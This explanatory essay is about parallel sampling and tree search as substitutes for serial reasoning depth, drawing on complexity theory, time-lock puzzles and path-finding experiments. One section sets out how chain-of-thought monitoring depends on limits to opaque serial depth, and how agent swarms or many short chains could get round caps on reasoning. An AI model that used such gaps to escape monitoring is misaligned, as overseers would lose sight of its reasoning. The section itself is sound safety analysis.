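# Parallel sampling and tree search as substitutes for serial reasoning depth

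## What it means to trade reasoning depth for parallel work

An AI system with a hard problem and a lot of computation available can run one long chain of reasoning, in which each step uses the result of the step before, or it can run many shorter attempts in parallel and combine their results. Parallel sampling (drawing many independent attempts from one model) and tree search (exploring a branching set of possible steps) both rely on parallel work. Many short attempts can replace one long chain almost perfectly for some problems, but for others, as far as anyone knows, they would need an impractical amount of computation to do so.

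A hundred people can count an election's votes much faster than one person, because each can take a pile and adding up the subtotals takes hardly any time. Extra players don't speed up a treasure hunt in the same way, because each clue gives the location of the next. The one way around this is to recruit enough players to search every hiding place in town at once. Someone then finds the treasure within minutes without reading a clue, but the number of players needed grows with the size of the town, however short the hunt.

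*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with Sudoku puzzles. A stack of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total effort. Extra solvers help with the easy puzzles, where many blanks can be filled in independently, but they mostly wait on the hard one, where each blank depends on the others.

### Depth, work, width and rounds

Computer scientists make this difference exact by drawing a computation as a graph. Each node is a small step that takes a fixed time, and an arrow runs from one step to another when the second needs the first's result. *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a page of University of Washington course notes, defines two quantities on such a graph. Work is the total number of steps, and so the time a single processor needs. Serial depth (the notes also call it span) is the length of the longest chain of steps in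 which each needs the one before, and so the time needed with unlimited processors.

When a machine executes the graph, the parallel width is the number of computations running at the same time. A round is a stretch of parallel work that ends with the processors exchanging or combining their results.

Processors can sum 1,024 numbers in parallel. In the first round, 512 processors each add one pair. In the next, 256 add the resulting pairs, and so on until a single addition gives the total. The work is 1,023 additions and the depth is 10, while the width starts at 512 and halves each round. A clerk who keeps a running total also does 1,023 additions, but each one needs the previous total, so the depth is 1,023.

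Depth is therefore primarily a property of a procedure, and a problem is only as serial as the shallowest practical procedure for solving it. It can be hard to tell from a problem's description how serial it is. In the web companion to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues compare one ball bouncing around a box with five. We could follow one ball bounce by bounce, but a formula gives its position after ten seconds directly. With five balls, every collision depends on earlier collisions, and nobody knows a general formula that gives their later positions without working through those collisions.

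### What extra processors can buy

In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a bound that ties these quantities together. Suppose a computation takes *t* steps with as many processors as it can use, and *q* operations in all. Then *p* processors can finish it in time *t* + (*q* − *t*)/*p*. In a slightly looser form that is easier to remember:

time on *P* processors ≤ work/*P* + depth

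If step *i* of the fully parallel version contains *s* operations, then *p* processors finish them in *s*/*p* time units, rounded up. Rounding up adds at most (*p* − 1)/*p* to each step, and summing over all *t* steps proves the bound.

For the sum of 1,024 numbers on 32 processors, Brent's formula gives an upper bound of 10 + 1,013/32, or just under 42 time units. Counting the rounds one by one gives the actual time, 36. With 512 processors the sum takes 10 units, and adding more doesn't make it faster. No schedule can take less time than the depth, or less than the work divided by the number of processors, *P*. When processors are scarce, the work term dominates and doubling their number nearly halves the time. Once *P* passes the ratio of work to depth (about 102 here), depth dominates and adding processors reduces the time only slightly. Brent ignored the time that processors spend fetching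 data and communicating, so real machines are somewhat slower.

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion from shares of running time. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, observed that about 40% of the instructions in production computing went on housekeeping with data, which looked sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share, but hardly cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that parallel machines could run at most five to seven times faster than sequential ones. The paper has no equations, but its argument is now a formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial and the rest splits perfectly, then

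speedup on *P* processors = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*P*)

With 10% serial work, 16 processors give a speedup of 6.4 and 1,024 processors give 9.9. No number of processors gives more than 10.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that Amdahl's formula underestimates the speedups achieved in practice. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors, whereas the formula predicts speedups of between 110 and 200. Gustafson attributed the difference to people running bigger problems on bigger machines. For example, they use a finer grid, which increases the parallel part of the work while the serial part stays about the same size.

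That objection is fair, and it applies to AI too. A laboratory with more processors can attack more problems, or try more approaches to each. But more processors don't raise the limit on speedup for someone waiting for the answer to one problem of fixed size. The serial part remains, and the only way past the limit is to find a procedure with less serial work.

In principle, such a procedure always exists. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that one can write out a giant lookup table with the right output for every possible input, and all its entries can be checked at once. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the input, and for 300 yes-or-no inputs it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The useful question is therefore how much parallel work it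 takes to replace a given amount of depth. For some problems, called inherently serial, theorists believe that no feasible amount would be enough.

Replacing even a modest amount of depth can take a very large amount of parallel work. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) examines how transformers, the networks behind most language models, recognise regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a small, fixed memory can check in one pass over a text. A transformer can do this if its depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length, but one of fixed depth needs a width that grows faster than any polynomial in that length.

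### How a language model gains depth by writing

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a transformer runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. A forward pass does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the number of layers is the same for hard and easy questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified this for Google's Gemma 3 models. They broke each forward pass into elementary operations and looked for the longest chain of dependent operations. That chain is at most 4,490 operations long for the smallest of the four models they analysed, which has one billion parameters, and at most 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. Doubling the length of the input adds only 8 operations to the small model's chain and 20 to the large one's, because the model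 can combine information from many tokens in a tree, as with the sum of 1,024 numbers.

A chain of thought, the text that a model writes step by step before its answer, allows more serial computation than a single forward pass. The model feeds each new token back into its first layer, so the next pass can build on it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this is the only way a result from the later layers of a standard transformer can reach the earlier ones. By writing a thousand tokens, the small Gemma model can therefore carry out a dependent chain of up to about 4.5 million operations, compared with 4,490 in a single pass.

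Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a constant-depth transformer that writes *T* steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with *T* gates can solve. In effect, the model computes one gate per step and writes down the result. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. These results show what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, not whether a trained model makes good use of its extra steps, a distinction Liu and colleagues also stress.

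Recent growth in depth has come from developers letting their models write more. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, compared open-weight models and found that depth per token closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over the years. By their count, which uses slightly different elementary operations from DeepMind's, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

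OpenAI's Astra model is now a partial exception. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) describes how part of the model sends its output through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. This looping adds depth without adding text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the resulting alarm by saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the loops have not yet changed depth much, but a developer could increase the number of loops far more easily than it could train a model with many more layers.

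### Attempts, searches and teams

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) divide the ways of using computation on an answer into parallel scaling, which generates independent responses and aggregates them, and sequential scaling, which covers everything else. This split is reasonable for their purposes, but it groups guided search and teams of communicating agents with a single long chain. For the trade between depth and width, it helps to separate independent attempts, guided search and communicating teams, because information moves differently in each.

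The system generates independent attempts without using one to inform another, and combines them once, at the end. In majority voting, the system takes the most common answer. This suits problems whose answers can match exactly, such as numbers, and works only if the most common answer is right. In best-of-*n*, the system draws *n* attempts and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is a test, a program or another model that checks whether an attempt is correct or rates how good it is. A single good attempt is enough, provided that the verifier scores it highest.

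Coverage, or pass@*n*, is the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give 63% coverage and five hundred give over 99%. Parallel sampling works best in cases like this. It works much less well when a correct answer needs more dependent steps than any one attempt can take. Each attempt then has to guess the steps it can't carry out, so *p* may fall to one in a billion, and high coverage would take billions of attempts.

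A search guided by scores uses parallel work more selectively, because it evaluates partial solutions before they are finished. Beam search extends several partial solutions by one step, scores the results, keeps the best few and repeats. For example, it might try four continuations of each of four partial solutions, then keep the best four of the sixteen results. Tree search explores a branching set of possible moves or steps and uses scores to decide which branches to extend. Unlike plain beam search, it can return to a branch it passed over earlier. Both methods can run many branches at once, but they still have some serial depth because they need scores before choosing what to extend next.

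In teamwork, agents exchange results between rounds. For example, one agent might prove a lemma that others use in the next round. This is the most flexible arrangement, but calling it "parallel" can be misleading. If a system divides a budget of 100,000 tokens into a hundred independent attempts of 1,000 tokens each, its longest dependent chain is about 1,000 tokens, plus the vote. If ten agents instead write 1,000 tokens each in each of ten rounds, and each round builds on the last, the longest chain is 10,000 tokens. No single agent call has written more than 1,000 tokens, but the team has reasoned ten times as deeply as any of the independent attempts. Such a team's success is therefore weak evidence that parallel work replaced serial depth, since the rounds may have supplied that depth.

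### Why the trade matters for AI safety

People who oversee AI systems read their chains of thought, and they trust this method partly because of an argument about depth. If a standard transformer can do only a limited amount of serial computation in one forward pass, long serial reasoning has to go through text that a monitor can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through human-readable text, and they suggest that developers may want to avoid designs that raise it. Other proposals would cap how long or how fast a system's chain of dependent steps may run.

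A limit on opaque serial depth and a cap on the whole chain of reasoning restrict different things. Under the definition that Sheffield and colleagues propose, a swarm of ordinary language-model agents that communicate in text has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass, however many rounds it runs. The swarm could therefore satisfy a strict limit on opaque depth and still reason for a month in readable text. A cap on the whole chain would prevent that, but it might not stop a developer from running a million short chains instead. The more often short chains can match one long chain, the less effective the cap is.

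Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, consider this a small worry for their own measure. They let the circuits that define depth contain up to 10²⁶ gates, an almost unlimited width, because complexity theorists doubt there is any good general way to substitute modest amounts of width for depth. This belief is widely held but unproven, and it concerns problems in their general form. Liu and colleagues, who argue for the importance of serial computation, concede that a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. A system under a cap would need only those instances and approximations, so how much the cap limits it depends on its tasks.

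## Repeated squaring: a calculation that extra machines do not shorten

Cryptographers have a use for a calculation that an opponent can't shorten by buying more computers. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, not even its sender, could read it before a chosen time had passed. A bidder could then seal a bid until an auction closed, and a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

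One way to keep a message unreadable for a set time is to encrypt it with a fairly short key, throw the key away and leave readers to try every possible key. If one computer needs a year on average to find the key, a thousand computers that each try a thousandth of the keys need under nine hours. The time also depends on luck, since the right key may be among the first that a reader tries.

Rivest and colleagues proposed repeated squaring instead. The puzzle's maker picks two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*, a starting number *a* and a number of steps *t*. The solver squares *a*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, for *t* squarings in total. The solver uses the last remainder, *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, to recover the key to the message.

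### A puzzle small enough to solve by hand

Take *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, so that *n* = 253, and start from *a* = 2 with *t* = 10. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which is 3 more than 253, so the solver keeps 3. The whole run is:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

If the secret key is 100, the maker publishes 100 + 71 = 171, and anyone who has worked out the 71 can subtract it. Two people can't split the run, because whoever takes the second half has to start from 81, and they don't know that number until the other person has finished the first half.

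The maker has a quicker way because they know *p* and *q*. Multiplying *p* − 1 by *q* − 1 gives 220. By Euler's theorem, 2²²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 253, so removing multiples of 220 from the exponent doesn't change the answer. If *t* is 1,000, the exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, but its remainder on division by 220 is 56, which takes about ten squarings to find. The answer is therefore the remainder of 2⁵⁶, which is 2³² × 2¹⁶ × 2⁸. The remainders of those three powers appear in the run above as 81, 9 and 3. Their product is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 163 on division by 253. The maker does fewer than twenty multiplications, compared with a thousand squarings for a solver.

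A solver of this toy puzzle could also cheat by noticing that the sequence returns to 4 at the 21st squaring and then repeats. Rivest and colleagues point out that a maker can choose primes that guarantee a very long loop, and that large random primes will almost certainly give one anyway. To use the maker's shortcut, a solver needs the product (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and computing it from *n* alone is provably as hard as factoring *n*.

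### LCS35

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, and Rivest set a puzzle, LCS35, whose solution would open it. He intended the puzzle to last 35 years, and later explained the estimate in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second in Java. Rivest assumed that computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another 5 times faster after that, and settled on about 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken some 850 years at the 1999 speed.

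Two solutions arrived in 2019, about 15 years early. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished on 15 April after three years and three months. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he used a free arithmetic library and an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary desktop processor. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reports that he used only one of the processor's cores. Simon Peffers's team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May after two months. It used a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for a single task.

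Both solvers did all 80 trillion squarings in order. Cryptophage was about twenty times faster because it did roughly 15 million squarings a second, compared with Fabrot's 780,000. Squaring a long number involves many small multiplications, and a chip can do some of them at the same time, which Rivest and colleagues had allowed for in 1996. Doing so makes each squaring faster but doesn't reduce the number that must be done in order, so another thousand desktop computers would barely have sped up Fabrot's calculation.

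The 1996 design also assumed that an individual could buy a single machine nearly as fast as any owned by a large intelligence agency. Judging by LCS35, a specialised chip can do in two months what takes a desktop computer three years. A time-lock puzzle therefore sets the number of steps much more reliably than the date of its solution. Rivest issued a successor in 2019, and MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives its solving time as at least 15 years.

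### Factoring, which does spread over many machines

The other way to open a time-lock puzzle is to factor *n* and use the maker's shortcut. Factoring takes an enormous amount of work, but most of it can be divided among many machines. In the number field sieve, the best method known for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, most of the work is collecting numerical relations, which different machines can look for independently.

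The public factoring records come from a list of challenge numbers that RSA Security published in 1991, each the product of two secret primes. RSA encryption depends on such products being hard to factor. A team needed several months and tens of thousands of computers to factor the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which a member of the RSA-250 team had expected to take about three times as much work as RSA-250.

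Sixteen days later, the record was broken again when Weis (2026) published *RSA-896*, which gives the two factors of a number with 896 binary digits, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, an Anthropic researcher, ran the job on idle GPUs, chips built for parallel arithmetic. Claude adapted existing factoring software to those chips. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to about 1,100 GPUs working at once. A series of repeated squarings that takes one machine thirty years would still take thirty years with 1,100 machines.

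The record implies that if a time-lock puzzle used an 896-bit *n*, someone with 1,100 GPUs could now open it in about ten days. The number of squarings the puzzle required would make no practical difference.

Larger numbers are still safe from this method. The minimum recommended size for an RSA key is now 2,048 bits, and *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts the gap between RSA-896 and a 2,048-bit key at 35 billion, and attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. That site still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026. Even with the lower factor, 30 GPU-years of work becomes 300 billion GPU-years, which would take a hundred million GPUs 3,000 years.

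A time-lock puzzle assumes that *n* is too hard to factor and that there is no other way around the squarings. Nobody has proved either assumption. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of "no obvious way to parallelize it to any large degree". People are paid to look for a better method, and none has been found in thirty years. That is decent evidence for both assumptions, but it only covers the methods people know. The same is true of the evidence for most claims that a task can't be done in parallel.

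### NC, P and the circuit value problem

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and other resources problems require, has a standard class, called NC, for the problems that parallel machines solve well. A problem is in NC if polynomially many processors can solve it in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input's size. "Polynomially many" means that the number of processors grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its cube. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a method whose time grows with the square of the logarithm takes roughly 400 rounds. Adding up a list of numbers and deciding whether a path joins two points in a network are both in NC.

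The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of polynomially many processors by doing their tasks one at a time. Most theorists believe that P also contains problems outside NC.

Showing that a problem belongs to NC can take decades. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair off *n* men and *n* women, if possible, given a list of who is willing to date whom. Researchers found fast parallel methods in the 1980s, but these use random bits and succeed only with high probability. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reported that five researchers had found a method that needs no randomness, settling a question about forty years old. The random methods had long suggested that such a method might exist. Repeated squaring has no comparable partial solution, so the matching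 result gives people who rely on time-lock puzzles only a slight reason to worry.

Some problems in P, called P-complete, are so general that a fast parallel method for any one of them would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output bit of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given its wiring and input bits. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates one by one, each after the gates that feed it. In a shallow circuit, many gates may be ready at once, but in a deep one this method can require evaluating a single long chain of gates in order.

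The circuit value problem is P-complete because one can unroll any polynomial-time computation into a circuit whose gates reproduce each step of the machine. Evaluating that circuit amounts to running the program. If someone could always evaluate such circuits in a few parallel rounds, they could run every polynomial-time program that quickly, including programs written specifically to make each step depend on the last. This would be very surprising, but nobody has ruled it out. It is therefore an assumption that P differs from NC, like the better-known assumption that P differs from NP.

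A proof isn't close either, despite recent progress in complexity theory. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but adds that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

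The same post describes an older result about circuit depth. An algebraic circuit computes a polynomial using only addition and multiplication. If the circuit has polynomial size and the polynomial has moderate degree, one can always rebuild the circuit so that its depth grows only with the square of the logarithm of the input size. Calculations of this kind therefore never need a long chain of steps.

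Repeated squaring falls outside that family because of its high degree. Squaring *x* repeatedly gives *x*², *x*⁴, *x*⁸ and, after *t* squarings, a polynomial of degree 2^*t*. One layer of multiplications can at most double the degree, so no algebraic circuit can build this polynomial in fewer than *t* layers. This proves repeated squaring serial only for a solver limited to adding and multiplying whole numbers. Solving the puzzle, however, requires only remainders, and a polynomial of much lower degree may give the same ones. The maker's shortcut uses such a polynomial, replacing a 302-digit exponent with the number 56.

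Theorists conjecture that repeated squaring is serial, but it is not known to be P-complete. If P differs from NC, the circuit value problem has no fast parallel method, but repeated squaring might still have one. Finding one would break time-lock puzzles but leave most of complexity theory unchanged. Even a proof of P-completeness would not be enough for cryptographers, because P-completeness concerns a problem's hardest inputs, while a time-lock puzzle is useful only if the random instances people generate are hard. In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015) require that the solution stay hidden from any adversary who runs for much less than the set time, even one with polynomially many processors.

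### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues extend this theory to machine learning. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

Liu and colleagues define a problem as parallel if it belongs to the class TC, and as inherently serial otherwise. TC contains the problems that circuits can solve with width polynomial in the input size and depth polynomial in its logarithm. The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, because such gates are a good match for neural networks. TC contains the same problems as NC, so the hypothesis needs the same unproved assumption, that some problems in P lie outside the class.

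They name four inherently serial problems, and the case is stronger for some than for others. The first is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours' states. In the automaton called Rule 110, eight simple rules can carry out any computation, so a general method for skipping ahead in it would work for every program. Predicting the motion of many bodies is similar. In 1982 Fredkin and Toffoli designed a computer made of billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls. Anyone who could predict where the balls end up without following their collisions could predict the computer's output without running it. Both cases rest on solid theory, given the assumption about P.

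For sequential decision problems, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about specially constructed cases, but their argument about mathematical questions is more of an analogy. The solution to a school word problem forms a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, and evaluating it resembles the circuit value problem with arithmetic in place of logic gates. That problem is P-complete in general, but a school problem has only a handful of steps and usually adds and multiplies a few quantities, so its degree as a polynomial stays low and one could in principle rearrange the arithmetic into a shallow calculation. The harder part of a competition problem is often finding the right approach, and the analogy doesn't establish how serial that search is.

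The paper also shows that a procedure can have many steps without adding serial depth. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from noise and clean it up over many passes through a network. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network has constant depth and the part of the output it generates has a fixed size, the model can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit could solve, even with infinitely many passes. In practice, image quality stops improving at around 300 passes, and one language model of this type performed about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network with the standard training objective, so other kinds of repeated refinement may still add depth.

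Liu and colleagues concede that typical instances may be easier than the worst case and that an approximate answer may be enough. Both limitations apply even to cellular automata and colliding bodies. If Rule 110 starts from a row of zeros, it stays at zero forever, so we can predict its state without simulating it. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas very well without tracking individual collisions between its molecules.

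Neither limitation helps solve a time-lock puzzle. Its maker chooses a random instance, and as far as anyone knows almost all random instances are hard. An approximate answer is useless, because a key that is wrong in one digit decrypts nothing. Few of the tasks that people give to AI systems are both this reliably hard and this intolerant of error, so repeated squaring is an extreme case. Some of those tasks are also hard for a different reason. Liu and colleagues say that for problems outside P, such as those that seem to require exponential search, the amount of computation matters more than how serial it is.

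### What unlimited width would buy

All these definitions allow only polynomially many processors. With unlimited processors, one could guess every possible list of squarings at once and keep the one that passes a check. Each list is easy to check in parallel, because one processor can confirm that 2 squared is 4 while another confirms that 81 squared leaves a remainder of 236. In the toy puzzle, ten unknown values with 253 possibilities each make about 10²⁴ lists, compared with ten squarings done in sequence. Liu and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for sequential decisions, where the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

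Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa found a better general method in 1985. They proved that any problem a deterministic Turing machine (the standard model of a computer that takes one step at a time) can solve in *T* steps, a parallel machine with shared memory can solve in time proportional to the square root of *T*. In symbols:

DTIME(*T*) ⊆ PRAM-TIME(√*T*)

The number of processors grows exponentially with √*T*, so it is roughly 2^√*T*, with a constant factor in the exponent.

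A lookup table makes such a speedup possible. The parallel machine divides the *T* steps into √*T* blocks of √*T* steps each. Within one block, the sequential machine can reach only the memory within √*T* cells of where it starts, so the number of situations it could face is exponential in √*T*, far fewer than the possible states of its whole memory. A separate processor handles each situation, and all of them compute at the same time what the sequential machine would do over the next √*T* steps, which takes about √*T* time. The parallel machine then follows the real computation by looking up one block after another, which takes about √*T* lookups.

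An ordinary processor finishes a computation of a million steps in about a millisecond. The theorem reduces this to around a thousand steps, but requires something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ processors. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. For LCS35, even if we count each squaring as a single step, 80 trillion steps become about 9 million, and the number of processors required has 2.7 million digits.

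With a realistic number of processors, the method gains very little. The number of steps in a block can be only about the base-2 logarithm of the number of processors, so a billion processors allow blocks of about 30 steps, and doubling that number adds one step per block. Even the 10²⁶ gates that Sheffield and colleagues allow when they measure opaque serial depth would permit blocks of only 86 steps.

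The shortcut through the factors requires factoring a 2,048-bit number, which *New RSA number factored* estimates would take about as much work as trying 2¹⁰⁷ keys. This is still out of reach, but it is far less than 2 to the power of 9 million, and it would replace 80 trillion dependent squarings with a few thousand multiplications. The shortcut saves more steps with less work because it uses a fact about remainders that has no equivalent in most other calculations, whereas Dymond and Tompa's method has to work for every program.

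## Finding a path in a graph: many short chains against one long chain

Finding a path through a graph has a fast parallel method, even though it looks as serial as repeated squaring because each step starts where the last one ended. The method requires workers to tell each other what they find. Mirtaheri and colleagues studied independent chains of thought, which share nothing until their results are combined at the end. They found that matching one long chain can take exponentially many short ones.

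The task uses a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A model receives the edges as a list of number pairs in random order, along with a starting vertex *s* and two possible targets, *t*₁ and *t*₂. Exactly one target is connected to *s*, and the model must identify it. In one example, the prompt lists the edges among 34 vertices, and the model must determine whether vertex 0 is connected to vertex 10 or vertex 27.

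The usual problem asks whether any path leads to a single target. A path is a short proof of a yes, but a no has no equally simple proof. With two targets, the task is to find which one can be reached, so some path always proves the right answer, and a guess is right half the time. The graph consists of two identical pieces with randomly numbered vertices, so a model can't recognise the right target by its surroundings.

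### Why a vote among very short chains fails

The paper's first theorem compares one long chain with many short ones. A transformer that writes a single chain can solve every instance if the chain's length can grow polynomially with the number of vertices, *n*. A chain that long has room for breadth-first search, which visits the neighbours of *s*, then their neighbours, and so on. If each chain instead has a constant length, say 50 tokens, however large the graph, then on some graphs the accuracy of a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains falls towards 50%, the same as guessing, as *n* grows.

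The theorem assumes that TC⁰ does not contain L. TC⁰ is the set of problems in TC that constant-depth circuits can solve. L is the set of problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Connectivity in undirected graphs is one of the hardest problems in L, so a constant-depth circuit for it would give one for every other problem in L. Most theorists doubt that such circuits exist, but nobody has proved that they don't.

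Adding a vote gives the short chains no new computational power because it adds almost no depth. A TC⁰ circuit can closely approximate one forward pass of a transformer. Writing 50 tokens stacks 50 of these circuits, so the depth is still constant. Running many chains in parallel adds width, and the vote adds a single majority gate on top. The chains choose their tokens at random, but Mirtaheri and colleagues show that one can build a fixed list of good random choices into the circuit. The chains and the vote together therefore still form a TC⁰ circuit.

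If this circuit did noticeably better than guessing on the two-target task, it could also solve ordinary connectivity. To test whether *s* and *t* are connected in a graph, we make two copies, shuffle the labels, start from *s* in one copy and offer both copies of *t* as targets. If *s* and *t* are connected, a reliable solver always picks the *t* in the same copy as the starting *s*. If they aren't, the two targets are indistinguishable and the solver picks that *t* only half the time. Repeating the test with different labels separates the two cases, which contradicts the assumption about TC⁰ and L.

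The theorem covers only chains of constant length, and it proves only that the number of chains must grow faster than any polynomial, which is a weaker bound than exponential growth. Real chains of thought run to thousands of tokens, so Mirtaheri and colleagues also needed a way to analyse chains of intermediate length.

### Counting queries to the graph

They simplify the problem by ignoring the transformer and counting how often an algorithm looks at the graph. In their vertex query model, the algorithm knows *s*, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and learns about the graph only by naming a vertex and receiving a list of its neighbours. They assume that the number of queries a chain of thought can make is at most proportional to its length. The idea is that a transformer with few layers can look only a few edges ahead before it writes the next vertex. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, nobody has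 proved that transformers are limited in this way.

The simplest test graph has two separate paths of *L* vertices each, with *s* at the end of one. An algorithm that walks along the path from *s* gets the answer with at most *L* − 1 queries. With (*L* − 2)/2 queries or fewer, any algorithm is right exactly half the time. For example, if each path has 100 vertices, 99 queries are enough to get the answer, but an algorithm limited to 49 does no better than chance.

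This is because the two paths, laid side by side, have 99 gaps between successive positions. Each query reveals what happens at two gaps at most, so 49 queries leave at least one gap unexamined. Whether the paths cross at that gap determines which target *s* leads to, but the query results are consistent with either possibility.

A chain that covers less than half the route can't contain a proof of the answer. On bridge graphs, even chains longer than the shortest path can fail. A bridge graph is a row of junctions, each joined to the next by a short route of length *l* and a long route of length 2*l*. The algorithm has to start at vertex *s* and can query only vertices that earlier queries returned. At each junction, it can't tell the routes apart until it has explored *l* vertices. A correct guess takes *l* queries and a wrong one takes at least 2*l*, so the average is at least 1.5*l* per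 junction.

The shortest path over *d* junctions has length *ld*, but a typical exploration needs at least 1.5*ld* queries. A chain with a budget noticeably below that succeeds only if it guesses well at an unusually large share of junctions, and the chance of this falls exponentially as *d* grows. A chain with a budget noticeably above 2*ld* almost always succeeds, because good and bad guesses average out over the junctions.

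With 1,000 junctions, the theorem caps the accuracy of a chain with 1.2*ld* queries at about 10⁻¹³ above one half, while a chain with 2.4*ld* queries fails at most about twice in a billion attempts. A vote among the shorter chains would need on the order of 10²⁴ of them to be right two-thirds of the time. The long chain can discover a wrong turn and carry on from there, whereas each short chain has to make nearly all its lucky guesses in the same attempt.

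### Models trained to find paths

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small language models, with four layers each, on bridge graphs with a dead end at every junction. In their notation, Bridge(*d*) is a graph of this kind with *d* stages, a short route of length 3, a long route of length 5 and dead ends of length 3. They wrote the training examples in three styles and gave every model the same number of training tokens:

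- Shortest-path chains list only the vertices on the shortest route.
- Path chains list the route that a depth-first search ends up with, which may include long routes but leaves out dead ends.
- Depth-first chains list every vertex in the order the search first visits it, wrong turns included.

A chain counted as evidence if it began at *s*, ended at a target and contained only vertices with a neighbour earlier in the chain. On Bridge(5), the model trained on depth-first chains produced evidence every time. The path model did so 11.16% of the time and the shortest-path model 0%.

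Simple counting nearly explains the two low scores. At the first junction there are three ways to go: the short route, the long route and the dead end. Every later junction has a fourth, the unused route back. A walker who chooses blindly takes the short route every time with probability

1 / (3 × 4^(*d* − 1))

which is 1/768 at *d* = 5. If either forward route will do, the probability rises to 32/768, or about 4%. The path model beat that figure because it sometimes backed out of a wrong turn. The shortest-path model's accuracy matched the blind walker's across the different graphs, so it evidently couldn't see which route was short before taking it.

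With a 1/768 chance of success per attempt, about 2,300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Each additional junction multiplies the number of attempts needed by four, but lengthens a complete depth-first record by only about ten vertices. In tests on Bridge(3), the accuracy of best-of-*n* closely followed the coverage formula for independent attempts. Majority voting improved more slowly. A chain that finds no path can only guess between the targets, and majority voting counts these guesses while best-of-*n* ignores them.

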